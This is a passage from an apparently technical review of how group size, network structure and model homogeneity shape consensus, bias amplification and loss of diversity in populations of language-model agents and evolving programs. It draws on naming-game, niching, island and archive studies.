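| 0.1 | 52.5% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 2 |

The crossover size is a/(m|h|), the group size at which G reaches 1. Below it, the outcome is close to random, and well above it the favoured label nearly always wins. The change is gradual. With h = 0.01, the favoured label wins 73% of the time at the crossover size of 20, and it takes 59 agents to reach 95%. Groups whose agents adapt faster have a higher crossover size, because each random message has more effect. Longer messages lower the crossover size. With four labels per message, it would be 5 in this example.

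A bias too small to find in single agents can determine which label a large group chooses. A researcher would need about 160,000 choices by single agents to distinguish a 50.25% rate of choosing the favoured label from 50% at two standard errors. With the same bias, a group of 800 would choose that label in practically every run, but in groups of eight the bias would be hard to distinguish from luck.

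Tanaka tested this with GPT-4o agents choosing between Dog and Cat. With eight agents, the winner varied from run to run. With 800, Cat won consistently, and group sizes in between showed the transition from one pattern to the other. These results fit the formula, but they cover only one model and one pair of words. The formula also assumes that agents' probabilities stay close together, which is realistic only when a is small, so the percentages in the table are approximate.

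### How long a group without a bias takes to agree

Tanaka tested the predictions about speed with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents saw the last ten labels they had received and chose among three labels, such as "vokhg", that were made up to avoid any existing preference. Tanaka tested nine group sizes from 2 to 32, with five runs of 30 rounds at each size. For each model, one value of a fit the growth of agreement at every size. Early growth per interaction fell roughly as 1/N², and the number of interactions needed for consensus rose roughly as N². In separate runs with four GPT-4o agents, early growth fell as 1/m when messages contained more labels.

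The evidence is weaker at both ends of the size range. Tanaka measured agreement by asking each agent for one label, so in a group of two, the agents give the same label by chance a third of the time, which looks like full agreement. At N = 32, the formula gives about 61 rounds to consensus, twice the length of the runs, even if a is at its maximum of 1. Tanaka notes that the formula overestimates the time when a is large, but the averages include only runs that ended in agreement, so the slowest runs of large groups are probably missing.

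Other versions of the game give different growth rates. In the classic naming game, the number of interactions needed to reach consensus grows as N^1.5. De Nobili and colleagues kept the classic rules but let a language model decide whether the listener accepts a name. For three small open models in groups of 50 to 150, they found average exponents between about 1.3 and 1.6. These exponents are rough because the largest group was only three times the size of the smallest. In Flint Ashery and colleagues' experiments, the number of rounds hardly changed with group size, so the number of interactions grew roughly in proportion to N.

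These results probably differ because the agents behave differently. In Tanaka's neutral model, nothing pushes the group towards the label that is ahead, so the group reaches agreement only by chance. Agents that keep a successful name and drop a failed one do push the group towards whichever name is ahead. Going from 24 agents to 2,400 multiplies the number of interactions needed by 10,000 if that number grows as N², by 1,000 if it grows as N^1.5, and by 100 if it grows as N.

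### Eleven word pairs at many group sizes

Running thousands of agents through a language model many times is too expensive for most researchers. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), from the same research group as the original experiment, replaced repeated model calls with a lookup table. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories, including the shorter ones at the start of a run. For each memory, the researchers recorded the probability that the model assigns to each word. A simulated agent then looks up its current memory in this table, called a policy, instead of calling the model again.

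To check the method, they compared the policies with 1,000 actual answers from Microsoft's Phi-4 for each of the 64 possible memories of three interactions. The policy and the answers differed at the 5% significance level for four of the 64 memories, and chance alone would produce about three such differences. In three further comparisons, simulated groups chose each word about as often as groups that called the model at every step.

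The study extracted policies from four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B) for eleven word pairs linked to social stereotypes, such as man/woman and old/young. In groups of 24, some groups amplified the preference of single agents, some reversed it, and some developed a preference that single agents lacked. The group results also differed between models. For her/his, single agents of all four models behaved almost identically, but QwQ and Phi-4 groups favoured "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups favoured "his".

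As groups grew, the favoured word won more often, until it won every run that reached agreement. For GPT-4o with the pair White/African, "African" won 63% of runs at the smallest group size plotted, then 72%, 98% and finally 100% as the size increased. The group size needed for a certain outcome varied widely. Two agents were enough for Llama with the pair short/tall, but for QwQ with Black/White, some runs still agreed on the other word in groups approaching 10,000.

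Tanaka's formula gives a rough estimate of how much the strength of the bias relative to chance, h/a, varies across this range. For fewer than one run in 1,000 to go against the bias, G must be about 7, which means h/a is about 3.5 if this happens at N = 2 and about 0.0007 if it happens at N = 10,000. The ratio can therefore differ by a factor of 5,000 between combinations of model and word pair, so a group size that is ample for one question can be far too small for another.

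The formula does not describe how Llama agents choose between "straight" and "gay". A single agent prefers "straight", but groups of six or more favour "gay". If the bias were constant, as Tanaka assumes, larger groups would choose "straight" more reliably rather than switch. They can switch because a Llama agent's preference depends on its memory. In a small group, the first few choices determine the outcome, and agents make those choices with almost empty memories. A larger group takes longer to agree, so the agents' responses to mixed histories can also affect the outcome. A researcher who tested only groups of up to five would therefore find the opposite preference from one who tested only groups of six or more.

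### The mean-field equation

Flint and colleagues also calculated what an infinitely large group would do, using an equation in which chance plays no part. Let x_k be the share of agents whose current memory is k. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

The first term covers agents that had memory k until an interaction changed it. The second covers agents whose memory becomes k. Agents meet at random, so an agent with memory i meets one with memory j at a rate proportional to x_i x_j. P_k(i, j) is the probability that the agent with memory i ends the meeting with memory k.

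P_k(i, j) comes directly from the policies. Suppose an agent with memory i chooses the first word with probability q_i and its partner, with memory j, does so with probability q_j. The probability that the agent's new memory records both choosing the first word is then q_i q_j. The probability that it records the agent choosing the first word and its partner the second is q_i(1 − q_j), and the other two combinations are calculated the same way. Each of the 1,365 memories has its own equation.

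Flint and colleagues tested whether full agreement on either word in a pair is stable, meaning that the group would return to it if a few agents deviated. For GPT-4o and Phi-4, agreement on either word is stable in all eleven pairs, so the word a group settles on depends on where it starts. Since every run starts with empty memories, a large group always follows nearly the same path to the same word. But a large group with a different history could end up on the other word and stay there.

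Llama is different because agreement on the less favoured word is often unstable. If a large Llama group agreed on "straight", a few deviations would move it towards "gay". For the pair "less"/"more", agreement on either word is unstable. Small groups still settle on one of the two by chance, but groups above a certain size stay mixed. Increasing the group size can therefore prevent agreement, as well as change which word the group agrees on.

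All these results come from groups of identical agents that choose between two words and in which any two agents can meet. Real groups will often have more options and more than one model, and either could change the outcome. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so researchers would have to measure the group sizes again for newer models.

### Agents that meet only their neighbours

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) put agents with the same policies on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Each agent interacted only with its neighbours, so the assumption that any agent can meet any other no longer held. In the sparsest network every agent had four neighbours, and in others a few agents, called hubs, had many more.

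Of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, 42 reached agreement in every run on every network. In 40 of these, the same word won most runs on every network, which suggests that full mixing is usually a good enough approximation for predicting the winner. The other two combinations both used GPT-4o. With full mixing, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and in all runs with larger groups. When each agent had four neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and 100% with 100,000. The reversal became more reliable as the group grew, so small group size doesn't explain it. A researcher who added agents without changing the network would have become more confident in an answer that holds for only one pattern of contact.

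The two remaining combinations were the Llama pairs that do not reach agreement in large groups, old/young and less/more. For old/young, no fully mixed group of 1,000 or more agreed, while every group with four neighbours per agent did. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the neighbours before every interaction, agreement disappeared again. Agreement therefore required lasting contact with the same few partners, and a simulation that matches only the number of contacts would miss this effect.

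Groups usually take longer to agree on sparse networks. When each agent had four neighbours, QwQ groups of 10,000 agents took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to agree as they did with full mixing. With 16 neighbours, none took more than 1.8 times as long. Llama was again an exception, with some groups agreeing faster on sparse networks.

### How few agents can overturn an agreement

A group that has agreed on a name may still change if some members keep using a different one. Flint Ashery and colleagues started groups in full agreement and added agents that always used the other name. The share needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the group had started with. The 2% figure came from groups of 48, so it means a single agent.

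Passaro and colleagues repeated this with 10,000 agents. On the network with the largest hubs, the median share of stubborn agents needed was 16% when they sat at random positions, 3% when they occupied the hubs and 35% when they had the fewest neighbours. A larger group offers almost no protection when its agreement is already fragile. For six Llama word pairs, between 1 and 32 stubborn agents out of 10,000 could move the group from its less favoured word to its favoured one.

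### A size above which agents fail to agree

Earlier research suggested that language-model agents can't agree at all in groups above a certain size, called the coordination limit. *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025), first released in 2024, used a different task from the naming game. The group starts evenly split between two meaningless opinions. At each step, one agent receives a list of the other agents and their current opinions, then replies with the opinion it will support. Agents have no memory, and the program keeps swapping the two labels to cancel out any preference for one of them.

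Let m now stand for the lead of one opinion over the other as a share of the group, so that a 60–40 split gives m = 0.2. For nearly all the models they tested, the probability that an agent picks the first opinion closely followed

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

They call β the majority force. At β = 0, an agent is equally likely to choose either option. At β = 2, an agent facing a 60–40 split joins the majority about 69% of the time. Physicists use the same formula for magnets in which every atom influences every other, and their theory of these magnets shows that a lasting majority forms only if β is above 1.

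Unanimity requires a higher β. When everyone else agrees, an agent still picks the other opinion with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N has around Ne^(−2β) dissenters at any time. The group will soon be unanimous only if this number is below about 1, so β must exceed ½ ln N, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Below that threshold, the expected time to unanimity grows exponentially with N, so in practice the group never becomes unanimous.

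For most models, β also fell as the list of opinions grew longer. De Marzo and colleagues set the coordination limit at the group size where the falling β meets the rising threshold, which was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agreed in all 20 runs, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. Models with better scores on a general knowledge test tended to have higher limits. De Marzo and colleagues compared the coordination limit to the limit of about 200 people that anthropologists have proposed for informal human groups.

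*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) reanalysed the limit using the same prompt and six models, half of them much newer. The models had no trouble following a strong majority of 75% to 25% at any group size, but the older models' response to a weak majority deteriorated in long lists. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even weak majorities almost perfectly at every size, and DeepSeek's β stayed at about 1.9.

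| Model | Limit in De Marzo and colleagues (β falls to ½ ln N) | Limit in Itkin (β falls to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | about 30 (version 3) | about 1,600 (version 3.3) |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | about 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | about 1,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | not tested | none |
| GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 | not tested | none |

Itkin then told GPT-4o how many agents held each opinion, changing nothing else. GPT-4o's β stopped falling with group size, and the limit disappeared. DeepSeek's β, which had never fallen, didn't change. This is good evidence that the limit depends on how the model handles a long list rather than on group size itself.

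It is less clear whether GPT-4o is unable to read the list. When Itkin asked it which opinion was more common, without asking it to take a side, its accuracy did not fall with group size. De Marzo and colleagues also found that simple counting got only slightly worse as lists grew longer. So GPT-4o can apparently find the majority in a long list, but does so less reliably when the prompt asks for something else. The added tally may also have worked partly by drawing attention to the numbers, which Itkin did not control for separately.

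The two columns define the limit differently. Itkin's limit is the size above which a group can no longer hold any majority, and De Marzo and colleagues' is the size above which it can no longer become unanimous. With a constant β of 1.9, DeepSeek has no limit by Itkin's definition, and a group of 1,000 would keep about 97% of its members on one side. By De Marzo and colleagues' definition, DeepSeek's limit would be about 45 agents, where ½ ln N passes 1.9, and this is lower than GPT-4o's limit. Anyone claiming that agents can't agree above some size therefore needs to specify how much agreement they mean.

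The format of the task matters just as much. GPT-4o has a limit of 80 agents when each must read everyone's opinion, but simulated GPT-4o agents in the naming game agreed in groups of 100,000. Each agent in that game remembers five meetings, each with one partner, and never sees a list of the whole group, so its memory stays the same length as the group grows.

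## How populations lose variety, and how little copies of one model start with

When every agent in a naming game uses the same word, the other words are gone. This is a problem for an open-ended experiment because selection and copying can only work with variants that still exist. Chance removes variants slowly in a large population, but competition can remove them as fast there as in a small one. Societies of language-model agents may also have very little variety to begin with if the agents all run on the same model, a problem that evolving programs don't have.

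### How fast chance removes variety

A common measure of variety is H, the probability that two individuals picked at random carry different variants. H is 0 when everyone is identical and close to 1 when almost everyone is different. In the Wright-Fisher model, two members of a new generation have the same parent with probability 1/N, and without copying errors they are then identical. Otherwise they have two different parents, who differ as often as any other pair. Each generation therefore multiplies the expected H by 1 − 1/N, and after t generations

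H(t) = H(0)(1 − 1/N)^t.

*Genetic Drift*, lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, gives the same result in terms of F = 1 − H, the probability that a pair is identical. Variety falls by half in about 7 generations at N = 10, 69 at N = 100 and 690 at N = 1,000. After 100 generations, a population of 1,000 still has 90% of its initial variety on average, while a population of ten has almost none. The formula uses the effective population size when that differs from the headcount.

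Copying errors restore some variety. If each birth has a small probability μ of producing an entirely new variant, H gains about 2μ(1 − H) per generation and loses H/N. Gains and losses balance at H = 2Nμ/(1 + 2Nμ). With one new variant per 1,000 births, H settles at about 0.02 for ten individuals and 0.67 for 1,000. Raising the error rate adds variety, but above a certain rate errors erase a population's adaptations faster than selection can accumulate them, as *On the potential for open-endedness in neural networks* (Guttenberg, Virgo and Penn, 2018) points out.

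The decay formula also applies to the neutral naming game, because Tanaka's measure of agreement, U, equals 1 − H. Variety in the game falls by a fraction of about a²/(mN) per round. If a round counts as a generation, ten agents that move a fifth of the way towards each single-label message therefore lose variety at the same rate as 250 Wright-Fisher individuals. They lose half of it in about 170 rounds.

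### The shrinking vocabulary of recycled text

In many agent societies, agents copy text from one another. They read what others have posted and write posts of their own, which others then read. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) studied a simple version of this loop. A generator counts how often words follow one another in a body of text and writes new text with the same frequencies. The new text replaces some or all of the old, and the cycle repeats.

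If a word makes up a share p of the text, a new batch of M words leaves it out with probability (1 − p)^M. A word that occurs once in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being missing from a batch of 10,000 words, but about a 0.005% chance with a batch of 100,000. When the batch replaces the whole text, a missing word is lost for good, because this generator produces only words that are already in the text.

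Riis proves that if a generator uses only the frequencies of single words, replacing all the text in each cycle produces exactly Wright-Fisher drift. The number of words written per cycle, M, takes the place of the population size N, however many agents write them. If each cycle replaces only a share α of the text, the random change in a word's frequency has a variance proportional to α²/M. Replacing half the text per cycle therefore causes a quarter of the loss of variety per cycle that full replacement does.

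How much variety seems to disappear depends on the measure. H depends mostly on common words, so with 120,000 words per cycle it would take about 83,000 cycles to fall by half. But a word that occurs only once has a 37% chance of disappearing in the next cycle. A researcher who tracked only H would see almost no change while the vocabulary shrank.

Riis illustrated the effect on longer patterns with a text generator based on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. It chose each word using the previous two and wrote 120,000 words per cycle, for ten cycles in each of five replicates. Rare two-word contexts disappeared, so the generator increasingly relied on one preceding word or none, and its prose became more generic. Another version avoided words that would soon lead to a context it had no data for. This let it use two-word contexts for longer, but its text became more repetitive.

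If agents publish whatever they generate, any stable state of the shared text contains no structure longer than the agents can produce from their short contexts. Some longer structure survives if publication favors a quality that requires it, such as correctness. Riis proves this for a simplified system and doesn't claim that modern language models follow the same equations.

In sandbox experiments, by contrast, an agent's underlying language model usually stays fixed during the run, so it can still produce a word that nobody has used for months. Words lost from the shared text can come back, much as mutation restores lost variants. This may be one reason posts on Moltbook have stayed varied.

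### Competitive exclusion

Drift weakens as a population grows, but competition does not. Suppose two variants live off the same resource and one leaves 1% more offspring. The ratio between them grows by 1% per generation at any population size. If they start in equal numbers, the worse variant's share falls below one in 1,000 after about 690 generations. In a population of a million, the worse variant has one copy left after about 1,400 generations, whereas drift would need about 690,000 generations to halve the variety.

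Ecologists call this competitive exclusion, and Guttenberg and colleagues describe it as the usual way in which diversity collapses in evolving systems. They explain that it matters for open-endedness because a population that can hold only one dominant form at a time keeps no record of earlier forms. It may go on changing, but nothing steers it away from those forms, so it can cycle through them again. Even where competition favours a stable mixture of types, a finite population may be unable to sustain them all.

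### How niches protect variety

Exclusion stops when variants do better the rarer they are. This happens in nature when species live off different resources, because a species that becomes rare leaves more of its own resource for each remaining member. Designers of evolutionary algorithms reproduce the effect with methods called niching. The best known is fitness sharing, which Sareni and Krähenbühl (1998), in *Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited*, compare with several alternatives. It divides each individual's fitness f by a count of similar individuals:

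shared fitness = f / Σ sh(d).

The sum runs over the whole population, including the individual itself. The function sh(d) is 1 for an identical individual and falls to 0 at a chosen distance. If one niche offers a fitness of 10 and another a fitness of 5, individuals in both do equally well when the first niche holds twice as many. If either niche becomes more crowded than that, individuals in the other do better, and the population shifts back toward this ratio.

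The method's main weakness is that the chosen distance has to reflect how far apart the good solutions lie, which the researcher seldom knows. A world with several limited resources has niches without a chosen distance, but the researcher may not know how many.

Chance can still empty a protected niche. Mahfoud (1995), in *Niching methods for genetic algorithms*, derived lower bounds on the population size that prevents this. For c equally supported niches, the reasoning goes as follows:

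1. Sharing keeps bringing the niches back to equal size, so each member of the next generation falls into a given niche with probability 1/c.
2. All N members miss that niche with probability ((c − 1)/c)^N.
3. The probability that at least one of the c niches ends up empty is then about c((c − 1)/c)^N.
4. For every niche to last g generations with probability p, this must be no more than 1 − p^(1/g).

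Solving for N gives

N ≈ ln[(1 − p^(1/g))/c] / ln[(c − 1)/c].

The table shows the result for p = 0.95, with unprotected variety for comparison.

| What the population has to keep | N for 100 generations | N for 10,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 protected niches | 42 | 62 |
| 20 protected niches | 207 | 296 |
| 100 protected niches | 1,212 | 1,671 |
| Half of its neutral variety, on average, without protection | 145 | about 14,400 |

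A run 100 times as long requires about 100 times as many individuals without protection, but only 20 more individuals with five protected niches. The difference is actually larger, because the last row requires keeping only half of the variety. The number and size of the niches matter much more than the length of the run. A niche that supports 1% of the population needs a total population of about 1,200 to last 10,000 generations with the same 95% probability.

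These figures are minimums because they assume that sharing fully restores the balance every generation. In *Sub-structural Niching in Estimation of Distribution Algorithms*, Sastry, Abbass and colleagues (2005) quote Mahfoud's formula only as a proportionality. The formula covers only the survival of niches the population has already found.

Sareni and Krähenbühl tested fitness sharing on a problem with five equally high peaks. With 30 individuals and 30 generations, two of the three rules for choosing parents failed to maintain all five. According to the formula, even ideal sharing would keep five niches for 30 generations only about 83% of the time. The most successful rule added the least randomness when allocating offspring.

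Protecting the parts of a solution can also take a smaller population than protecting whole solutions. Sastry and colleagues used strings of five blocks, each of which could be all zeros or all ones, so there were 32 equally good combinations. A standard niching method needed larger populations to keep all 32 for longer. Their method protected the two versions of each block, from which it could rebuild any combination. It needed a much smaller population, whose size did not depend on the number of generations, but it took longer to find the solutions initially.

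### Islands

Dividing a population also protects variety. Suppose 1,000 individuals live on ten isolated islands of 100, and their differences don't affect reproduction. Each island loses variety ten times as fast as an undivided population would and eventually becomes uniform. But each island changes independently, so they often end up with different variants. Nine times out of ten, two individuals picked at random come from different islands, and such a pair is as likely to differ as it was at the start. So the whole population keeps about 90% of its variety indefinitely.

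Migration between islands gradually removes this advantage, and selection can too, by leading every island to the same solution. A world in which offspring settle close to their parents works like a set of overlapping islands. The protection may be weak, though, because local clustering barely raised the effective size in Deffner and colleagues' simulations.

Recent evidence comes from evolutionary search with language models, in which a model rewrites programs, a scoring function tests the results, and the better programs are rewritten again. *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026) removed the parts of one such system one at a time. Merging its islands into a single pool reduced performance the most, because the search settled early on a few dominant kinds of program.

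Islands alone don't guarantee variety. *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) compared three methods, each with two pools of programs, on circle packing, the problem of fitting circles into a limited space. With plain islands, both pools ended up in the same region and supplied equal shares of the best programs. In another method, the pools stayed apart, but one got stuck with low scores and supplied none of the best programs. Only the study's own method, which ran a "cold" and a "hot" pool, kept the pools different while both supplied some of the best programs, with 68% coming from the cold pool.

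A researcher can check whether islands differ by comparing the distances between programs on the same island with the distances between programs on different islands. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) did this for ten islands, sampling 50 programs from each and measuring distance by what the programs did as they ran. Its islands became more distinct than those of FunSearch, an earlier system, although both systems used the same ten-island structure and differed only in how they managed the population. So the number of islands doesn't determine how much variety they preserve.

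More islands also leave fewer trials for each. In *AdaEvolve* (2026), two fixed islands beat five on circle packing (2.619 against 2.589), but five beat two on a signal-processing task (0.609 against 0.551). The second comparison is weak because the spread of the five-island scores (0.081) was larger than the difference. There is little reason to expect one number of islands to be best for every task.

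### Archives

An archive keeps old variants permanently, so they can become parents long after better ones have appeared. Drift and competition can no longer delete a variant, though they can still affect how often the search uses it.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with agents that rewrite their own code. The experiment started with one coding agent, built around a fixed language model. In each of 80 iterations, the system picked a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studied its benchmark results, proposed an improvement and edited its own code. The resulting agent entered the archive if it could still edit code, and about half could.

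The table compares this rule with two others on SWE-bench and Polyglot, both collections of programming tasks.

| Choice of parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Always the latest working agent (no archive) | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Any agent in the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Without an archive, the system is a population of one, and a single bad edit holds back everything that follows. Much of the gap between 23% and 50% therefore comes from being able to go back to a better version. The best-agent rule also allows this, so it is a fairer test of variety. It did about 10 points worse on SWE-bench than the full archive. A likely reason is that the final agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents. A rule that always branched from the best agent would not have built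 on them.

There is little evidence for those 10 points. A single SWE-bench run takes about two weeks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system, not the alternatives, and only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. On Polyglot, the archive and the best-agent rule differ by four tasks out of 50.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor system whose agents can also rewrite the procedure they use to improve themselves. The researchers ran each version of the system five times. The median score for predicting which research papers a conference would accept was 0.710 with an archive and 0.0 without one. The median score for designing reward functions for a simulated robot was 0.372 with an archive and 0.116 without one. Both differences were statistically significant.

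The first result is less dramatic than it looks, because the starting agent scored zero on paper review for not giving its answers in the required format. The median of zero means that most runs without an archive probably never fixed this problem, though their 95% confidence interval reached 0.560, which suggests that at least one did. As in the earlier system, removing the archive also left a population of one, so neither result separates the benefit of variety from the benefit of being able to undo mistakes.

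### Different programs with the same idea

A population can look varied even though most of its members rely on one idea. *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (2026) found this in searches for new molecules. With four language models, the average chemical difference between molecules stayed moderate, at 0.46 to 0.59, while the dominant scaffold, or core structure, came to account for 66% to 94% of the selected molecules. The study found strong support for this kind of collapse in 23 of 40 molecule runs and 13 of 25 runs on a second problem. It could not establish collapse in any of the 25 runs on a third.

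More variety is not always better. *LEVI* (2026) measured the distances between the programs in its final archives under three settings, on two scheduling problems. The most varied archive consisted mostly of low-scoring programs, while the standard setting produced less variety but higher scores. A high average distance is therefore weak evidence that a run is still exploring anything useful, so it helps to report how many distinct ideas the programs use and how well each performs.

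### How many independent agents one model provides

Evolving programs usually differ because they inherited different code. Agents built on the same language model share all its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. They may have different prompts and memories, but they all have the model's quirks.

The cost of this can be calculated for averages. Suppose each agent produces a number, such as the price it offers, and these numbers have variance σ². If the correlation between any two agents is r, the average over N agents has variance

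σ²[1 + (N − 1)r]/N.

An average over n independent agents has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of agents:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

| Correlation r | N = 10 | N = 25 | N = 1,000 | Limit for very large N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 20 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

With r = 0.1, going from 25 agents to 1,000 raises the effective number only from about 7 to about 10. Adding more agents can never raise it above 1/r.

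The value of r depends on what the researcher wants to generalise about. Suppose half of all language models choose a certain action 30% of the time and the other half choose it 70% of the time. A single choice by an agent on a randomly selected model has a variance of 0.25, of which 0.04 comes from the difference between models. For two agents on the same model, r is therefore 0.04/0.25 = 0.16, so 1,000 agents on one model count as about six independent agents in a study of language models in general. In a study of that one model, r is 0 and all 1,000 count, provided the agents haven't interacted. Once they read each other's messages, their choices become correlated and r rises above 0.

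The formula applies to averages and shares, such as the percentage of agents that cooperate. It doesn't cover every effect of group size. Tanaka's groups of 800 GPT-4o agents behaved very differently from groups of eight, even though all the agents ran on one model, because each still made its own random choices. A rumour also has more agents to reach in a town of 1,000 than in a town of 25, even if they all think alike.

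### How similar language models' answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) examined answers from more than 70 language models to 100 requests with many possible good answers. Models often repeated themselves when given the same request again. Different models also gave very similar answers, sometimes sharing long passages.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the original study overstated the problem. That study compared how similar answers to the same request were with how similar answers to unrelated requests were. But any two metaphors about time are somewhat alike because both are about time. With a stricter comparison, much of the similarity disappeared, but not all of it. The reanalysis also contradicted the original study's best-known example, in which models' metaphors about time supposedly fell into just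 two groups. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim to settle whether the hivemind is real.

Comparing models with people who answer the same requests avoids much of this difficulty. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) did so for 23 models in 13 languages. It used cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The averages were:

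| Two answers to the same request from | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| the same model | 0.857 |
| different models | 0.750 |
| different people | 0.657 |

Answers from one model were more alike than people's answers in every language, and the difference was statistically significant in 271 of the 299 combinations of model and language. Answers from two different models were still more alike than people's, but by roughly half as much.

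Cosine similarity can't be used as the r in the formula for effective numbers, however. If it could, even an unlimited number of people would count as only about 1.5 independent people (1/0.657). Responding to the same request makes people's answers similar, but it doesn't make one person's deviation from the average predict another's. To estimate r, researchers would have to measure the same behaviour in many agents on several models and calculate how much of the variance lies between models.

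### Personas and mixed models

Researchers often try to make agents more varied by giving them different personalities. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing prompts reliably raised the measured diversity of answers. But the differences between agents may fade over time, as they did on Chirper.ai.

Different personas also don't necessarily make extra agents useful. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, had groups of one to eight agents discuss test questions for three rounds. The agents in a group all ran on the same model but had different personalities, beliefs and areas of expertise. With the larger models, accuracy typically rose and then fell as the group grew. Removing some or all of the persona attributes from Llama agents changed their accuracy but not this pattern.

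The exact peak is uncertain because each subject had only 17 questions, repeated three times. In one test on abstract algebra, accuracy was 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight, or 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51. The experiment also tests variety only indirectly. Li, Gu and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of coordinating more agents, which could hide any benefit from more varied opinions.

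Mixing models should help more, provided that the models differ in the behaviour under study. In a large group divided equally among k models, the average correlation between two agents is about

r_same/k + r_different(1 − 1/k),

where r_same applies to two agents on the same model and r_different to two on different models. With r_same = 0.1, a single model gives at most ten effective agents. Four models raise the limit to 40 if they are uncorrelated with each other, but only to about 12 if the correlation between models is 0.08. Adding a model whose behaviour is almost the same as the others' therefore achieves little, even if another company built it.

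*DEI* (2026) compared mixed and single-model groups in an evolutionary search for small competing programs called warriors. In each group, four searches ran side by side and shared what they found, using the same total number of model calls as a lone search. The mixed groups produced the most broadly successful warriors. In most conditions, single-model groups did about as well as a lone search or better. The study also reported results for each of its four models separately, and all four did best in mixed groups. The advantage of mixing therefore didn't come only from including a stronger model, since even the strongest model gained from working with weaker ones.

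## Why evolving worlds stagnate and whether larger ones go further

A population can stay varied and still stop producing anything new. Tierra and Avida each generate a diverse mix of programs early on and then stop innovating, even though mutation keeps altering the code. Researchers need a way to tell useful novelty from mere change before they can find out whether a larger world would have kept innovating for longer.

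### Evolutionary activity and the shadow run

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, proposed the first general test. It follows components, which can be genes, whole genotypes or biological families, depending on what the researcher can record. Each component has a counter that goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists. Useful components tend to last, so their counters climb. Three statistics summarise the counters at any moment:

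- **Diversity** is the number of components present.
- **Mean activity** is the sum of all the counters divided by the diversity.
- **New activity** is the sum of the counters in a narrow band just above the level that luck could explain, again divided by the diversity.

To find that level, the researcher runs a shadow of the world. Births and deaths happen in the shadow whenever they happen in the real run, but chance alone decides which individuals are born or die, so components last only by luck. The band for new activity lies around the count that is equally likely in both runs.

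A world has stopped adapting if its new activity falls to zero. If new activity stays positive but diversity and mean activity level off, new adaptations are replacing old ones without adding to them. A world is in the top class if new activity stays positive and total activity (diversity times mean activity) grows without limit. In practice, the running maximum of total activity has to keep growing at least in proportion to time.

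By this test, the fossil record shows open-ended evolution, but Echo, a simulated world whose agents fight, trade and mate, does not. The comparison is slightly uneven. Nobody can run a shadow of life on Earth, so Bedau and colleagues assumed that any family successful enough to leave fossils was probably well adapted.

### Resetting the shadow

In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, Channon applied the test to Geb worlds of at most 400 agents. The components were parts of the genetic rules that build each agent's neural network. Geb passed, but Channon then found two faults in the test.

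One fault is that after a few million time steps the shadow contains a different population from the real run, so it no longer shows what luck would do to the real one. Channon therefore reset the shadow to match the real run every 1,000 time steps and scored each component separately. A component gains a point if it survives the interval only in the real run, and loses a point if it survives only in the shadow. A gene that survives 100 intervals in the real run, but disappears from the shadow in 40 of them, scores 40 instead of 100. Luck is as likely to lower a score as to raise it, so the most negative score indicates how high a score luck alone could produce. No score in 20 runs fell below −30, so Channon treated anything above 30 as adaptive.

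The other fault is using the mean. A single gene that never dies out keeps adding to its counter, which raises the mean forever even if nothing else accumulates. Channon switched to the median, and Geb's median activity still kept growing in a typical run.

In two sets of 20 runs, five populations effectively died out and three got stuck when the only remaining species stopped reproducing. Channon blamed the small worlds, which have room for only one or two species at a time. Some evidence supports this explanation. When Channon introduced a few agents from other runs into a stuck world, the newcomers quickly took over. A larger world would be more likely to contain such rivals already.

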